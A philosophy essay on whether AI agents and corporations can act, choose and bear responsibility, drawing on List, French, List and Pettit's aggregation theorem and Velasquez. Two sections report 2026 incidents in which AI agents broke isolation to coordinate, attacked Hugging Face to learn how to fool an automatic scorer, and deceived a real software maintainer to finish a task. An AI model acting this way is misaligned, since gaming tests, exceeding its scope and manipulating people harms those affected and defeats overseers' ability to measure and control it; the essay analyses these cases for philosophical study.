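Causal control means that two claims about what would have happened are true. Suppose List raises his arm in a committee because he intends to vote yes. He would not have raised it without that intention, and he would have raised it again with the same intention in similar circumstances. No exact pattern of activity in his brain passes this test, because a slightly different pattern would also have raised his arm. For an AI agent, this adds to the earlier test of whether it acts for a reason the requirement that its actions stay the same when only minor details of the computation change.

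Almost 60% of the professional philosophers in a recent survey called themselves compatibilists, meaning that they think free will is possible even if earlier causes fix everything. Some compatibilists don't think free will requires alternative possibilities. Dennett gave the example of Martin Luther, who reportedly said "I can do no other" when he refused to renounce his criticism of the Church. We still regard Luther as having acted freely. List thinks free will does require alternatives, and that Luther could have renounced his criticism, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. List therefore has to explain how a system that runs on fixed rules can have alternatives.

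On his account, what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. Suppose an agent has to free up disk space and finds two folders of temporary files, A and B, that are equally large and equally safe to delete. Suppose also that four complete states of the machine fit this description and differ only in a number the program uses to break ties.

| Complete state of the machine | The agent's goal and beliefs | What the program does next |
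|---|---|---|
| 1 | needs space; A and B are equally good | deletes A |
| 2 | needs space; A and B are equally good | deletes B |
| 3 | needs space; A and B are equally good | deletes A |
| 4 | needs space; A and B are equally good | deletes B |

If the machine is in state 3, only one thing can happen:

> possible given state 3: {delete A}

The agent's goal and beliefs, however, are the same in all four states, and they leave two outcomes open:

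> possible given the goal and beliefs: {delete A, delete B}

Roughly speaking, many language models pick each word using numbers that look random but that a fixed rule generates from a starting value. In principle, the same text and starting value always give the same answer, but the same text can give different answers if the starting value changes.

The natural objection is that the agent seems to have a choice only because we don't know enough about its state. An engineer who could read the tie-breaking number would know which folder the agent was about to delete. A tossed coin also has two possible outcomes if we describe it only as "a tossed coin", but nobody thinks the coin chooses between them.

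List can answer the part about ignorance. Both outcomes remain compatible with the agent's goal and beliefs even after the engineer has read the number, so what is possible at the level of goals and beliefs doesn't depend on what anyone knows. The coin, unlike the agent, has no goals and no control. But the example also shows that an outcome can be open without being a choice. The tie-breaking number, which is neither a belief nor a goal, selects A over B. By List's own condition, the agent therefore controls whether it deletes temporary files, but not whether it deletes A rather than B.

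Suppose instead that folder B is the user's only backup and the agent has information about what the backup is for. All four states then lead it to delete A. This time the agent has control, because different information would have led to a different deletion. But its goal and beliefs allow only one outcome, so it has no alternatives in the case where it acts for a reason.

The same difficulty affects List's example of ordering in restaurants. He prefers drinks without alcohol, and his friends can predict what he will order, but he insists that he could order something else. If our description of him includes this preference, there may be no brain state that fits the description and leads him to order wine. He can avoid this by counting an action as possible if he could do it were he to prefer it. This is close to his account of intentional explanations, in which we start with a set of options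 and then ask how the agent evaluates them. In this sense the agent with the backup also has alternatives, since it has the command for deleting the backup and would use it if its goals were different. This is a reasonable sense of "could have done otherwise", but it depends much more on the agent's abilities than on the difference between levels.

Other philosophers would reject both versions. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil cite Helen Steward, who argues that if earlier events fixed everything, nothing would be up to even a simple animal. Since she holds that some animals are agents, she concludes that earlier events don't fix everything. On her view, nothing would be up to a program whose every step follows from the last. Adding physical noise wouldn't obviously help, because the noise wouldn't be up to the program either. For anyone who doesn't share her view, determinism is a poor reason to treat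 AI agents differently from people, since it would threaten human choices just as much.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those later joined the attack.

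Unnoticed faults in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible to complete as intended. These agents looked for a general way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but still joined in.

No human directed these steps, so the agents were independent of human supervision in the plainest sense. OpenAI had the authority to stop them, which is important on Nyholm's view, but it wasn't using that authority, so this doesn't explain what the agents did. Many of them, however, took direction from other agents. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had at some point received work that traced back to it. It would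 therefore be misleading to describe what the agents did as 700 separate decisions.

The agents' goals were less independent. The set-up had given them the goal of passing the test, and learning about the scorer served that goal, so Popa could call the attack the pursuit of a sub-goal. But OpenAI wanted to measure what the agents could do, and a pass obtained by deceiving the scorer would have defeated this purpose. So although OpenAI's goal explains why there was a test, we can explain the attack only by the goal that the agents actually pursued, which no human at OpenAI had.

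Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group. This looks like a new goal of the kind van Lier and Muñoz-Gil describe, but the behavior of some of these agents has a simpler explanation. They believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose, and a method that worked for everyone might have rescued them too.

Part of the evidence for causal control is a mistake the agents made. Early on, they had found a way to produce answers that would have passed, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not built any such check. The false belief explains why the agents kept looking for ways to fool one, which would be hard to understand from a description of the computers alone. List's condition could be tested by giving similar agents the correct information and seeing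 whether they stop looking.

METR's account of the motive has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also relied on the reasoning that the agents had written down. The experiments on transplanted reasoning described earlier suggest that such text helps to produce an agent's actions, but it may omit other causes.

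### Nineteen actions in 122 test runs

Later the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI had given seven models a cybersecurity challenge, over 122 runs in total. Its *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of these runs. Mythos 5, the model that tried to manipulate a software maintainer in Fourie's opening case, took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm in the real world.

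According to AISI, the agent acted as it did "to complete the task it had been set". Nobody had told it to deceive people or specifically told it not to manipulate them. AISI had also given the agents internet access, switched off some of the developers' safety filters, and had no system for monitoring the runs in real time. AISI therefore set the goal, and the agent found the means without supervision. This is similar to a salesman lying to customers to meet his employer's target. The target explains why he wanted the sale, but we would still say that he chose to lie. The comparison does not settle who should answer for the agent's lie, because the salesman understands what is wrong with lying and the agent may not.

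In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. This belief would help explain its behaviour, but not fully, because the agent behaved similarly in other runs where it had everything it needed.

Mythos 5 took no unsanctioned action in 34 of its 43 runs. This doesn't prove that it could have done otherwise in the other nine, since the runs weren't identical and the difference could also be due to chance. A more informative experiment would repeat the challenge with a clear instruction not to deceive real people. If the deception stopped, while small changes of wording that kept the meaning made no difference, we would have evidence that the agent's behaviour depends on what it is told and not just on chance.

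Even then we would need to know what the agent thought it was doing. AISI calls the evidence mixed and cannot yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. What the agent did intentionally depends on what it had noticed, as with Anscombe's squeaking pump. If it thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise, it may have decided to deceive a character without deciding to deceive a real person.

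## How a corporation can be an agent

The way we talk about companies does little by itself to show that they are agents. Newspapers report that a car maker has decided to close a factory, or that a bank misled its investors, and few readers ask which person did so. But as *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* points out, we can also say that a car is burning fuel without treating the car as a person. To show that a company is an agent, we would need a sense in which the company itself, and not just the people who work there, has goals and acts on them.

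Fourie cites the philosopher Virginia Held, who argued that a collective with a decision procedure can be morally responsible but a random collection of individuals can't. Passengers on a delayed train may all want the same thing, but they have no procedure for deciding anything as a group. A company has one, and the best-known account of corporate agency starts from it.

### From individual acts to a corporate decision

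Peter French argued in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979) that a company has an internal decision structure with two parts. The first is an organisation chart, which shows who holds which position and who answers to whom. The second is a set of rules for how the company makes decisions and which policies those decisions must follow.

Suppose a chain of bakeries is considering whether to buy the mill that supplies its flour. Years ago, its board adopted a policy of buying a supplier if, and only if, the supply is at risk and the purchase would pay for itself within eight years. The decision might go like this:

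1. The head of purchasing reports that the mill may close. Because the chart gives her this job, her report goes to the chief executive. The same remark from a driver in the canteen would probably go nowhere.
2. The finance department estimates how soon the purchase would pay for itself, and the lawyers check the contract. Each department comments on the others' papers, which filters out some of the authors' private hopes and grudges.
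3. The chief executive puts the purchase on the agenda, with the notice that the rules require.
4. The three directors vote. Two raise their hands, and the chair announces that the motion has passed.
5. The secretary records the decision, the finance director signs the contract, and the bank transfers the money.

According to French, the vote can be correctly described both as two people raising their hands and as the company deciding to buy a mill, just as Anscombe's man at the pump is both moving a handle and filling a tank. The second description of the vote is true because of the company's decision structure. If two directors had agreed on the purchase over dinner, the company would not have decided anything, because its rules require a meeting.

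The company's reason can also differ from the directors' reasons. One director may vote to buy the mill because she owns land next to it, and another because he wants to please the chair. The company buys it to secure its flour supply, since that is the purpose of the policy. The policy takes the place of Davidson's favourable attitude, and the reports take the place of the belief. In French's own example, executives of Gulf Oil vote on whether to join a uranium cartel. He holds that when such an act carries out established policy, the company does it for reasons of its own.

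Critics object that the organizational chart rarely shows how a company really decides. For example, the chair may have settled everything by telephone beforehand. French could count informal habits as part of the structure, but that would make it harder to tell the company's decision from a manager's private scheme.

A more serious difficulty is that rules can make one thing count as another without producing an agent. The rules of a lottery make a numbered ball count as the winning draw, but the lottery doesn't want anyone to win. If the company is an agent, its decisions should also be coherent. And if it is an agent separate from its directors, its views should not simply copy theirs. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit developed an argument about both points.

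### When majorities contradict each other

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, ask how a group can form a rational set of views from its members' views. They consider only judgments that accept or reject a claim, not preferences or degrees of confidence. The difficulty arises when the claims are logically connected, as they are under the bakery's policy. Let p be the claim that the flour supply is at risk, and q the claim that the mill would pay for itself within eight years. The company should buy the mill if "p and q" is true.

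Now change the story so that the directors disagree as follows.

| | p: the supply is at risk | q: the mill pays for itself | p and q: buy the mill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | yes | yes | yes |
| Director B | yes | no | no |
| Director C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each director is consistent. But if the board votes on each claim separately, the company accepts that the supply is at risk, accepts that the mill would pay for itself, and denies that both are true. No director holds this combination of views. It arises because A and B form the majority on the supply, A and C form the majority on the mill, and only A accepts both claims.

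Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. A court should find a defendant liable for breach of contract if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. If three judges divide as the directors do, the defendant wins when they vote directly on liability but loses when they vote on each of the two issues and derive liability from the results. List and Pettit call the first method conclusion-driven and the second premise-driven.

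A group can even adopt a measure that every member opposes. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and they can bear the loss. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims and accepts the other two, so all three oppose giving up the pay rise. But each claim has a majority of two to one, so under the premise-driven method the group gives up the pay rise and buys the guard.

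Taking one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it votes in September on whether to cut other spending, the earlier votes limit how it can consistently vote. A company's signed contracts and published forecasts limit its later decisions in the same way.

### The impossibility theorem

It is natural to blame majority voting, but List and Pettit proved that the trouble is more general. They assume a group of at least two members and an agenda that includes p, q, "p and q", and the denial of "p and q". They look for a rule that turns the members' judgments into the group's judgments and meets three conditions:

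- *universal domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of members' judgments, provided that each member's own judgments are rational;
- *anonymity*: it makes no difference who holds which view, so the result stays the same if two members swap all their views;
- *systematicity*: the group's answer on a claim depends only on the members' answers on that claim, and it does so in the same way for every claim.

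The group's judgments must also be rational, which means they must be complete, consistent and deductively closed. They are complete if the group accepts either each claim on the agenda or its denial, and consistent if it never accepts both. They are deductively closed if the group accepts any claim on the agenda that follows from others it has accepted. The theorem is that no rule satisfies all of these requirements.

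The bakery's board shows why. Two directors accept p, two accept q, and two accept the denial of "p and q". Since each claim has two supporters, anonymity and systematicity require the group to treat all three alike. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, it has rejected the denial of "p and q", so completeness requires it to accept "p and q". But p follows from "p and q", and the group has rejected p.

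This reasoning does not depend on majority voting. The same problem arises for any larger odd number of members. On a board of five, for example, two directors could accept both claims, one only p, one only q, and one neither, which again gives the three claims equal support. With an even number, half the members can accept "p and q" while the other half deny it, so the rule must treat a claim and its denial alike.

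A group therefore has to give something up, and List and Pettit describe four workable ways of doing so.

| What the group gives up | What it does instead | The drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Members discuss the matter until their views line up | Discussion may not bring this about |
| Anonymity | One member, or a few, has the final say | Other members' views may not count |
| Systematicity | The group votes on the premises and derives the rest | Members must agree on which claims are the premises |
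| Completeness | The group accepts a claim only with special support | Many questions stay open |

Views "line up" if the members can stand in a row so that, for each claim, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent.

The last method works if the required majority is large enough. For k claims, counting a claim and its denial as one, more than (k − 1)/k of the members must agree. The bakery has three claims to settle, so more than two thirds must agree. For each accepted claim, fewer than a third of the members then withhold support, so at least one member supports all the accepted claims. Since her views are consistent, so are the group's. On a board of three, however, this rule requires unanimity, so the divided directors would settle nothing.

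If the bakery answers all three questions consistently, it must hold at least one view that most of its directors reject. It can accept both premises and buy the mill, although B and C oppose buying. Or it can decline to buy, but then it has to reject p or q, each of which most directors accept. List and Pettit suggest that many corporations implicitly leave such choices to their directors, who have authority to keep the company's position consistent unless the shareholders revolt.

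### How much follows from the theorem

Suppose the bakery uses the premise-driven method. Director A still accepts both claims, but B and C now reject both. As before, A favours buying the mill and the other two oppose it. But this time neither p nor q has a majority, so the company declines to buy, whereas before it bought. We therefore can't infer the company's view on the purchase from the directors' views on it alone. In this sense, a group's attitudes are not a simple function of its members' attitudes on each question.

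The members' judgments on the premises still determine the result, so anyone who had the ballots and knew the rule could calculate what the company would decide. Philosophers call this kind of dependence supervenience. Under a given rule, the group's attitudes can't change unless some member's attitudes do. List and Pettit think that minds depend on brains in a similar way. The comparison shows that a group can depend on its members in this way and still be an agent, but it doesn't show that any group is one.

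The argument also doesn't show that the company has a mind. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* describes a premise-driven constitution as containing "a kind of logical computer" that draws whatever conclusion follows. A clerk with a list of rules could do this part. The harder part comes if B and C see that their votes are leading to a purchase they think so unwise that one of the premises must be false. List and Pettit acknowledge that one person's premise can be another's conclusion. Logic doesn't settle which to give up, so a person in the company has to think about it.

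An intentional agent needs consistent judgments, goals, and the means to act on them. The bakery has reports about the mill, a policy on supplies, and staff and money to carry the policy out. If a new report showed that the mill was safe, the bakery would normally stop the purchase. This is a good case for intentional agency in List's sense, but it doesn't establish that anyone could rightly blame the company. The case is weaker for a company whose only owner decides everything, because its views are just the owner's.

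### Velasquez on who acts

Manuel Velasquez argued in 1983 that corporations do not originate acts in the way moral responsibility requires. He held that an act originates in the person who performs it by moving a body they directly control. The bakery has no body, and the finance director moves the hand that signs the contract. In Fourie's summary of the objection, the corporation shapes its members' intentions and carries them out, but its actions always begin with the members.

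In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), Velasquez also argues that individual members are always causally responsible for any corporate act. He cites newspaper reports about National Semiconductor, a chip maker that pleaded guilty in 1984 after a scandal over faked tests. According to one headline, two workers had tried to stop the cheating. If so, other people must have carried it out, and we can forget them when we talk about what "the company" did.

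Velasquez also argues that a core argument for separate corporate agents rests on the fallacy of division, the elementary mistake of assuming that whatever is true of a whole is true of its parts. A choir can sing a chord of four notes and no single singer can, but this doesn't make the choir something other than the singers. Similarly, no one director bought the mill, but it doesn't follow that something other than the directors and staff bought it, because they may have bought it together. The aggregation argument is less exposed to this objection, since it explains how the company's view can differ from what the directors think. Even so, the directors could reply that together they adopted a rule and accepted its results.

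A defender of corporate agency can accept that every corporate act is physically carried out by a person and still deny that this settles who acted. Suppose a company's board approves a purchase and the finance director signs the contract. If she had been ill, her deputy would have signed it, but if the board had decided against the purchase, neither of them would have. By List's test for causal control, the contract was signed because of the company's decision, and it made no difference who signed it. This is compatible with Velasquez's causal thesis, because a company and its members can both be causes of the same event.

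A related worry is that companies are puppets controlled by other people. Kendy Hess answered it in 2014 by arguing that suitably organised companies act from their own "actional springs", a phrase she takes from the philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji, and from their own mechanisms for responding to reasons. The bakery's eight-year limit could be one such spring. A manager may think the limit is silly, but she applies it at work, and so will her successor. The company also responds to reasons if it shortens the limit after several bad purchases. Björnsson and Hess later describe such companies as having equivalents of beliefs, desires and intentions that are distinct from those of their members.

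Hess's reply is more convincing for some companies than for others. A subsidiary that does whatever its parent company orders has few motives of its own. A large firm with thousands of shareholders may have no single person who can control it. Even so, its directors could vote to replace its policy, whereas a person has no internal committee that can vote to change her values.

### Real intentions and "as-if" intentions

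Velasquez also argued in 2003 that the intentions we ascribe to corporations are only "as-if" intentions. People have intrinsic intentions because each of them has a conscious mind in which beliefs and purposes literally reside. A company can have intentions only in one of two weaker senses. We may describe it as having a purpose by analogy, because it behaves somewhat like a person who has one. Or someone may have stipulated that we treat it as if it had a purpose, as the law often does.

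In *Collective intentionality and the social sciences*, Deborah Tollefsen (2002) argues that certain groups are literally intentional agents. Her *Interpreting Organizations* bases this view on interpretationism, which holds that something is an intentional agent if and only if we can interpret it. *Groups as Agents* starts from how we ordinarily make sense of one another, which is much like taking Dennett's intentional stance. We do this without inspecting anyone's brain, so Tollefsen sees no reason to demand that we inspect a company's inner workings.

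Suppose a rival firm wants to buy the same mill. The rival's owner knows the bakery's policy and finances, so she predicts that the bakery will keep raising its offer only as long as the purchase would pay for itself within eight years. She doesn't need to know who sits on the board, and her prediction would probably still hold if every director were replaced.

Tollefsen requires an agent to have a rational point of view, as well as behavior that we can successfully predict. The agent deliberates from this point of view, which is also a source of authority and responsibility. This requirement excludes one of Dennett's examples, an apple tree that blossoms in autumn because somebody has lit a small fire under it. The tree doesn't weigh the evidence, even though we could say that it "thinks" it is spring. A company's board can compare two reports, notice that they conflict and ask for a third.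 The directors make the comparison, but they do so as the company's directors, and they may reach a conclusion that each of them would reject in private.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives two further reasons to take ascriptions to groups literally. It argues that their explanatory power is evidence that they are not simply false, and that if they were mere metaphors, lawyers, journalists and social scientists would constantly be spreading falsehoods. The second argument is weak, because non-literal statements need not mislead anyone, as when a forecaster says that the sun will rise at six. The first is stronger, although an ascription could also explain a lot because it summarises what many individuals are doing. The article accepts that someone can reject the metaphorical reading without believing in a group mind.

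Some philosophers take the middle position that groups accept claims but don't believe them. During a trial, a barrister may accept that her client is innocent, whatever she believes. A board's vote is similar, since people can't normally make themselves believe something by voting for it. But a company also relies on information that nobody has voted on. If the bakery's ordering system doubles the flour order before Easter every year, the expectation of higher sales guides the company's actions much as a belief would.

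Velasquez could accept all of this and still call the company's states "as-if" beliefs, because no conscious mind contains them. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether an intention requires a conscious mind. Himma's argument about AI systems also depends on the premise that it does. If that premise is true, Velasquez's thesis is secure, but the way companies behave does not support the premise.

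### Whether groups exist as agents

A more radical doubt is whether group agents exist at all. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, argues that group behaviour is just the behaviour of individuals who have synchronised their intentions. She draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of how human cooperation evolved. When people run to the same shelter in a storm, each only wants to get out of the rain. When early humans hunted an antelope together, each had a role and knew that the others shared the aim. Later, in groups too large for everyone to know everyone else, common conventions let strangers cooperate. Individuals gained new abilities at each stage, but Spiegel sees no stage at which a group agent came into being.

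She uses the theory of judgment aggregation to make the same point. A rule of aggregation turns individual intentions into a synchronised one. If some hunters want hares and others want antelopes, and they can't hunt both, a majority may settle the matter. The theory can describe all this in terms of only the individuals, their circumstances and the rule. On her view, what people call Russian aggression is really many individuals waging a war together. Michael Bratman had earlier explained shared agency similarly, through individuals' interlocking plans and without a group mind.

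Spiegel is right that the theorem doesn't prove the existence of groups. It is a result about rules, and it would hold even if three strangers typed their answers into a machine. But her test for existence is whether our best scientific theories describe a thing, and List appeals to a similar test. He holds that social science represents firms, courts and states as pursuing goals and could not otherwise make sense of their behaviour. So they disagree about whether social science needs to attribute goals to these groups.

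Tomasello's evidence concerns hunting parties and cultures, in which people share aims or norms. But a company's driver may deliver bread every day without knowing or caring whether the company wants a mill. Spiegel requires one intention common to all members, the wish to belong to the group. For the driver, this may be only a wish to keep his job, which explains very little about what the company buys.

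An account in terms of individuals could still explain the purchase if it included the chart, the policy, the records, and everyone's expectation that the others will follow them. It would then contain most of what French called the decision structure. We can also explain the purchase by the corporation's aims, even if this structure is only people and paper, as an individualist can fairly insist. Similarly, we explain a dog's scratching at a cupboard by its wish for food, even though the dog is only cells.

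The comparison with the dog has a limit because directors, unlike a dog's cells, have opinions about what the whole should do. Sometimes their private aims explain a company's act better than its policy does. If the director who owns land next to the mill falsified the figures to get the purchase through, her plan to profit from it would best explain the purchase, and she would have used the company as her instrument.

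## The argument from corporations to AI systems

The bakery can decide to buy a mill although it has no brain and no body of its own. Several lawyers and philosophers have concluded from cases like this that AI systems can be agents too. In full, the argument is:

> 1. Companies are agents because they meet certain functional conditions: they have something like beliefs and goals, and can act on them.
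> 2. What a thing is made of doesn't affect whether it meets these conditions.
> 3. Some AI systems meet them.
> 4. So those AI systems are agents.

Philosophers call this a parity argument, because it depends on treating two cases alike unless someone finds a relevant difference between them.

A weaker argument rests only on the premise that companies are nonhuman agents. It follows that something can be an agent without being human, so AI agency can't be dismissed simply because computers aren't human. But this gives us no reason to think that any particular AI system is an agent, since many nonhuman things, such as glaciers, aren't agents.

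The stronger argument depends on its first premise, that companies are agents because they meet the functional conditions. A company can answer letters in French because some of its staff know French. A program that sends the same letters may know French, but we can't infer that it does. Similarly, a company might have beliefs and goals only because it consists of people who have them. The company would still meet the functional conditions, but they wouldn't fully explain its agency. An AI system could then meet the same conditions and lack whatever the staff contribute.

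The comparison can also be used to argue against agency or responsibility in both cases. List notes in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that Hakli and Mäkelä have argued against the moral responsibility of both robots and collective agents. If companies have only "as-if" intentions, as Velasquez holds, and the two cases are alike, then AI systems have only "as-if" intentions too. Parity requires us to treat companies and AI systems consistently, but it doesn't establish whether both are agents or neither is.

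In *Corporate Moral Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, Singer (2015) compares the long debate about whether corporations are moral agents with the newer debate about "moral machines". He writes as a pragmatist, and pragmatists judge concepts by the difference they make in practice. On this approach, we might have good reason to treat companies as moral agents but no similar reason to treat machines that way. He also considers the debate about corporations inconclusive, which makes corporate moral agency an uncertain starting point for an argument about AI.

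### List's parallel

List bases the first premise on his claim that we can't make sense of what some organisations do without treating them as agents. The claim doesn't cover every group. Workers on strike act together, but the agents are still the individual workers. List applies similar limits to AI and suggests that some of the simpler systems are better seen as advanced tools.

List supports the parallel by comparing Dennett's test with Alan Turing's. Turing proposed to judge a machine's intelligence by whether an observer could tell its written answers from a person's. List expects the two tests to mostly agree, so that something we can successfully interpret as an agent will probably do well in a suitable imitation game, and vice versa. For a self-driving car, the game might be to drive like a human in heavy traffic.

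However, the tests may be better evidence of agency for corporations than for AI systems. Developers train language models on human writing, so we would expect the models to resemble human agents in conversation whether or not they are agents. Nobody designed the bakery to sound like a person, so if we have to ascribe goals to it to explain its purchases, imitation is less likely to be the reason the explanation works.

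List goes further and describes group agents as a special case of AI, with social instead of electronic "hardware". He borrows the idea of "social software" from Rohit Parikh, who used it for procedures, such as voting systems, that can be seen as computations carried out by people. The comparison is helpful because organisations and programs both take in information from several sources, have to keep their judgments consistent, and revise them when new information arrives. But if companies count as AI systems, "some AI systems are agents" follows immediately from "companies are agents", and we learn nothing about electronic systems.

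Companies and AI systems also differ in how they relate to people. Directors and staff make up a company, whereas engineers only cause an AI system to exist and work as it does. List and Pettit needed their theorem because a company's views depend on its members' views and might seem to be nothing more. No such theorem exists for AI systems, but List thinks none is needed, because an AI system's states don't depend on its makers' states in this way. An adult is likewise a separate agent from the parents who helped make them who they are.

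He adds that AI systems could become more autonomous than companies, since they can run with little or no human participation. This is a good answer to the objection that an AI system's actions are really its engineers' actions. But running without human help doesn't show that the system acts, since a tornado needs no human help either. We still need evidence for the third premise, such as results from the experiments on whether an agent's goals and information guide what it does.

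In his later paper on free will, List extends the parallel to choice and control, and calls companies and AI systems two examples of a similar phenomenon. He concludes that we should judge both by the same conditions, which is a more modest conclusion than that of the parity argument. He doesn't claim in that paper that any current AI system has free will.

### Laukyte's argument for rights

Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, argues from companies to rights. She holds that an artificial agent should have rights similar to a group agent's if it meets the same four conditions:

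- *Rationality*: its behaviour makes sense given its information and goals. A working thermostat set to 25 degrees in a room at 15 would fail if it responded by cooling the room to 10.
- *Interaction*: it acts among other agents and affects them.
- *Responsibility*: it faces morally significant choices, can judge them, and controls what it does.
- *Personhood*: it can take part in a system of mutual obligations, for example by making contracts and keeping them.

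The rights would depend on the agent's abilities and would come with duties. An artificial agent with a right to make contracts, for example, would have a duty to perform them.

The second condition excludes almost nothing, because Laukyte thinks that anything that acts in an environment interacts with other agents. The third is much harder to meet. She imagines a military robot that comes across a child soldier about to shoot at civilians. The robot faces a morally significant choice whatever it does, but to meet the condition it must also be able to recognise what is at stake. A company can do this through its members, but Laukyte acknowledges that an artificial agent has none.

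She gives two answers. The first is that robots might learn to behave correctly by observing people, and nothing in principle prevents them from learning to reason about what they do. The second is that, meanwhile, we can take the intentional stance and interpret their behaviour as if they reasoned morally. The first answer is reasonable, but it concerns future systems. The second lets us predict what robots will do, but it doesn't justify blaming them. If the robot only behaves as if it understood that it must protect civilians, we can't fairly resent it for ignoring a duty it never understood.

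Her conclusion is conditional, so it can hold even if no present AI system meets the conditions. A more general difficulty is that the law doesn't use these conditions to decide which companies have rights. A shell company with one owner, no staff and no policies can own a house and sue a tenant. It has these rights because they are useful to people. Legislators could give an AI system rights for the same reason, but they would have to show whom the rights would help, and granting them would not be evidence that the system was an agent.

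Laukyte also considers the objection that groups have members and artificial agents generally don't. She replies that a group is a single entity whose agency isn't the sum of its members' agency, so this difference doesn't invalidate the comparison. Her reply may hold for agency, but blaming a company also affects its members.

### Bhargava and Velasquez's reply

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) focus on the effect on people in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, published 36 years after Velasquez first attacked corporate responsibility. They quote several writers who defend blaming or punishing robots by pointing to companies. Gabriel Hallevy, for example, argues that since criminal law already covers corporations, which are abstract, it would be unreasonable to exclude AI systems, which are physically much more like humans.

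Bhargava and Velasquez answer that companies consist of people and act through them, whereas AI systems neither consist of agents nor act through any. They review the usual reasons for and against holding companies responsible, which means subjecting them to blame or sanctions, and conclude that none helps decide about AI. The table leaves out one reason, which concerns harms for which no individual is to blame.

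| Reason | Bhargava and Velasquez's reply |
|---|---|
| For: people could otherwise misbehave through a company and escape blame | They are already to blame for setting up a company for that purpose |
| For: members will set up checks on one another | An AI system has no members to motivate |
| Against: innocent staff, customers and shareholders suffer | An AI system is not a group of people |
| Against: the individuals who did wrong escape punishment | No individual carried out the AI system's act |
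| Against: individuals have less to fear in future | No individual took part in the act, so there is nobody to deter |
| Against: we may sacrifice members to the company's interests | Chips and motherboards are not agents |

Some of these replies are doubtful for present AI agents. If a court shut down a system that schedules a hospital's operations, patients would suffer even though they aren't part of the system. People also often take part in what an AI agent does, such as by approving its commands one at a time. Someone who approves a harmful command has done more than create the agent.

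Bhargava and Velasquez also assume without argument that if these reasons make little sense for AI, the corporate case has little relevance to AI responsibility. But a reason for blaming something is different from a condition for being an agent. A dog, for example, can act even though we have no good reason to fine it.

#### The mortgage lender

Bhargava and Velasquez's main example of the difference is a program that approves mortgages. A racist programmer wrote it, and its decisions show racist patterns. He later gives up his racist beliefs, but the program continues as before. They contrast this with a group whose members all give up their racist beliefs. They think the group would fundamentally change, because its members would begin to remove its racist policies.

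A real bank may change much more slowly. Suppose it refuses loans in certain districts under a rule that somebody introduced decades ago for racist reasons. Staff without any racist beliefs could apply this rule for years and never notice whom it excludes. The bank's decisions, much like the program's, will change only when someone notices the pattern, traces it to the rule, and has the authority to remove it.

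The bank still differs from the program because it contains people who can correct its rules, while the program depends on people outside it. This affects whether we can reasonably expect each of them to reform. But it is a difference in ability, and it would shrink if a lending system could check its own decisions for bias and correct them.

#### Whether members excuse the company

The paper's more fundamental objection applies even if companies have beliefs and intentions. Suppose that a car maker's managers knowingly sell a dangerous model and are to blame for it. According to Bhargava and Velasquez, the company then has an excuse, because it could do only what its members made it do. They compare it to a man who commits a crime because an evil neuroscientist has altered his brain. An autonomous AI system needs no programmer to carry out its acts, so it would not have this excuse. They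 therefore think it may be easier to argue for AI responsibility directly than by way of companies.

The comparison with the neuroscientist is weak. He interferes with the man's decision from outside, whereas the managers' votes and orders are how the company makes its decisions. They are more like a woman's own brain, and we don't excuse her on the grounds that her brain made her act. The comparison fits better when somebody bypasses the company's procedures, as the director does when he falsifies figures to get the mill bought.

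Bhargava and Velasquez also ask how a company's intentions are supposed to cause what its members do. In their example, a mafia boss at a wedding plans to murder a rival. His toddler, who thinks he is holding a toy gun, shoots the rival first. The boss wanted this death, but he didn't commit the murder, because his intention didn't cause the shooting. Similarly, a company might intend an outcome that its staff bring about for unrelated reasons.

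List's test for causal control gives at least part of an answer. The test is whether the staff would have acted differently if the company had decided differently. Bhargava and Velasquez claim that defenders of corporate responsibility can't explain why BP would have an excuse if a foreign government's mole had caused its oil spill. With List's test they can, because the mole would have caused the spill whatever BP had decided. The same test applies to AI systems, so work on companies offers something useful for thinking about AI.

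The reply is about moral responsibility, so even if all of it succeeded, it wouldn't show that AI systems lack beliefs and goals, or that the parity argument fails when "agent" means only an intentional agent. Bhargava and Velasquez also accept that companies are a precedent for giving AI systems legal personhood, but they think this tells us little about morality, since courts have also held pigs, rats and grasshoppers criminally responsible.

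### Who is deterred when software pays the fine

A fine deters someone who compares costs and benefits only if the expected penalty exceeds the expected gain:

> p × F > G

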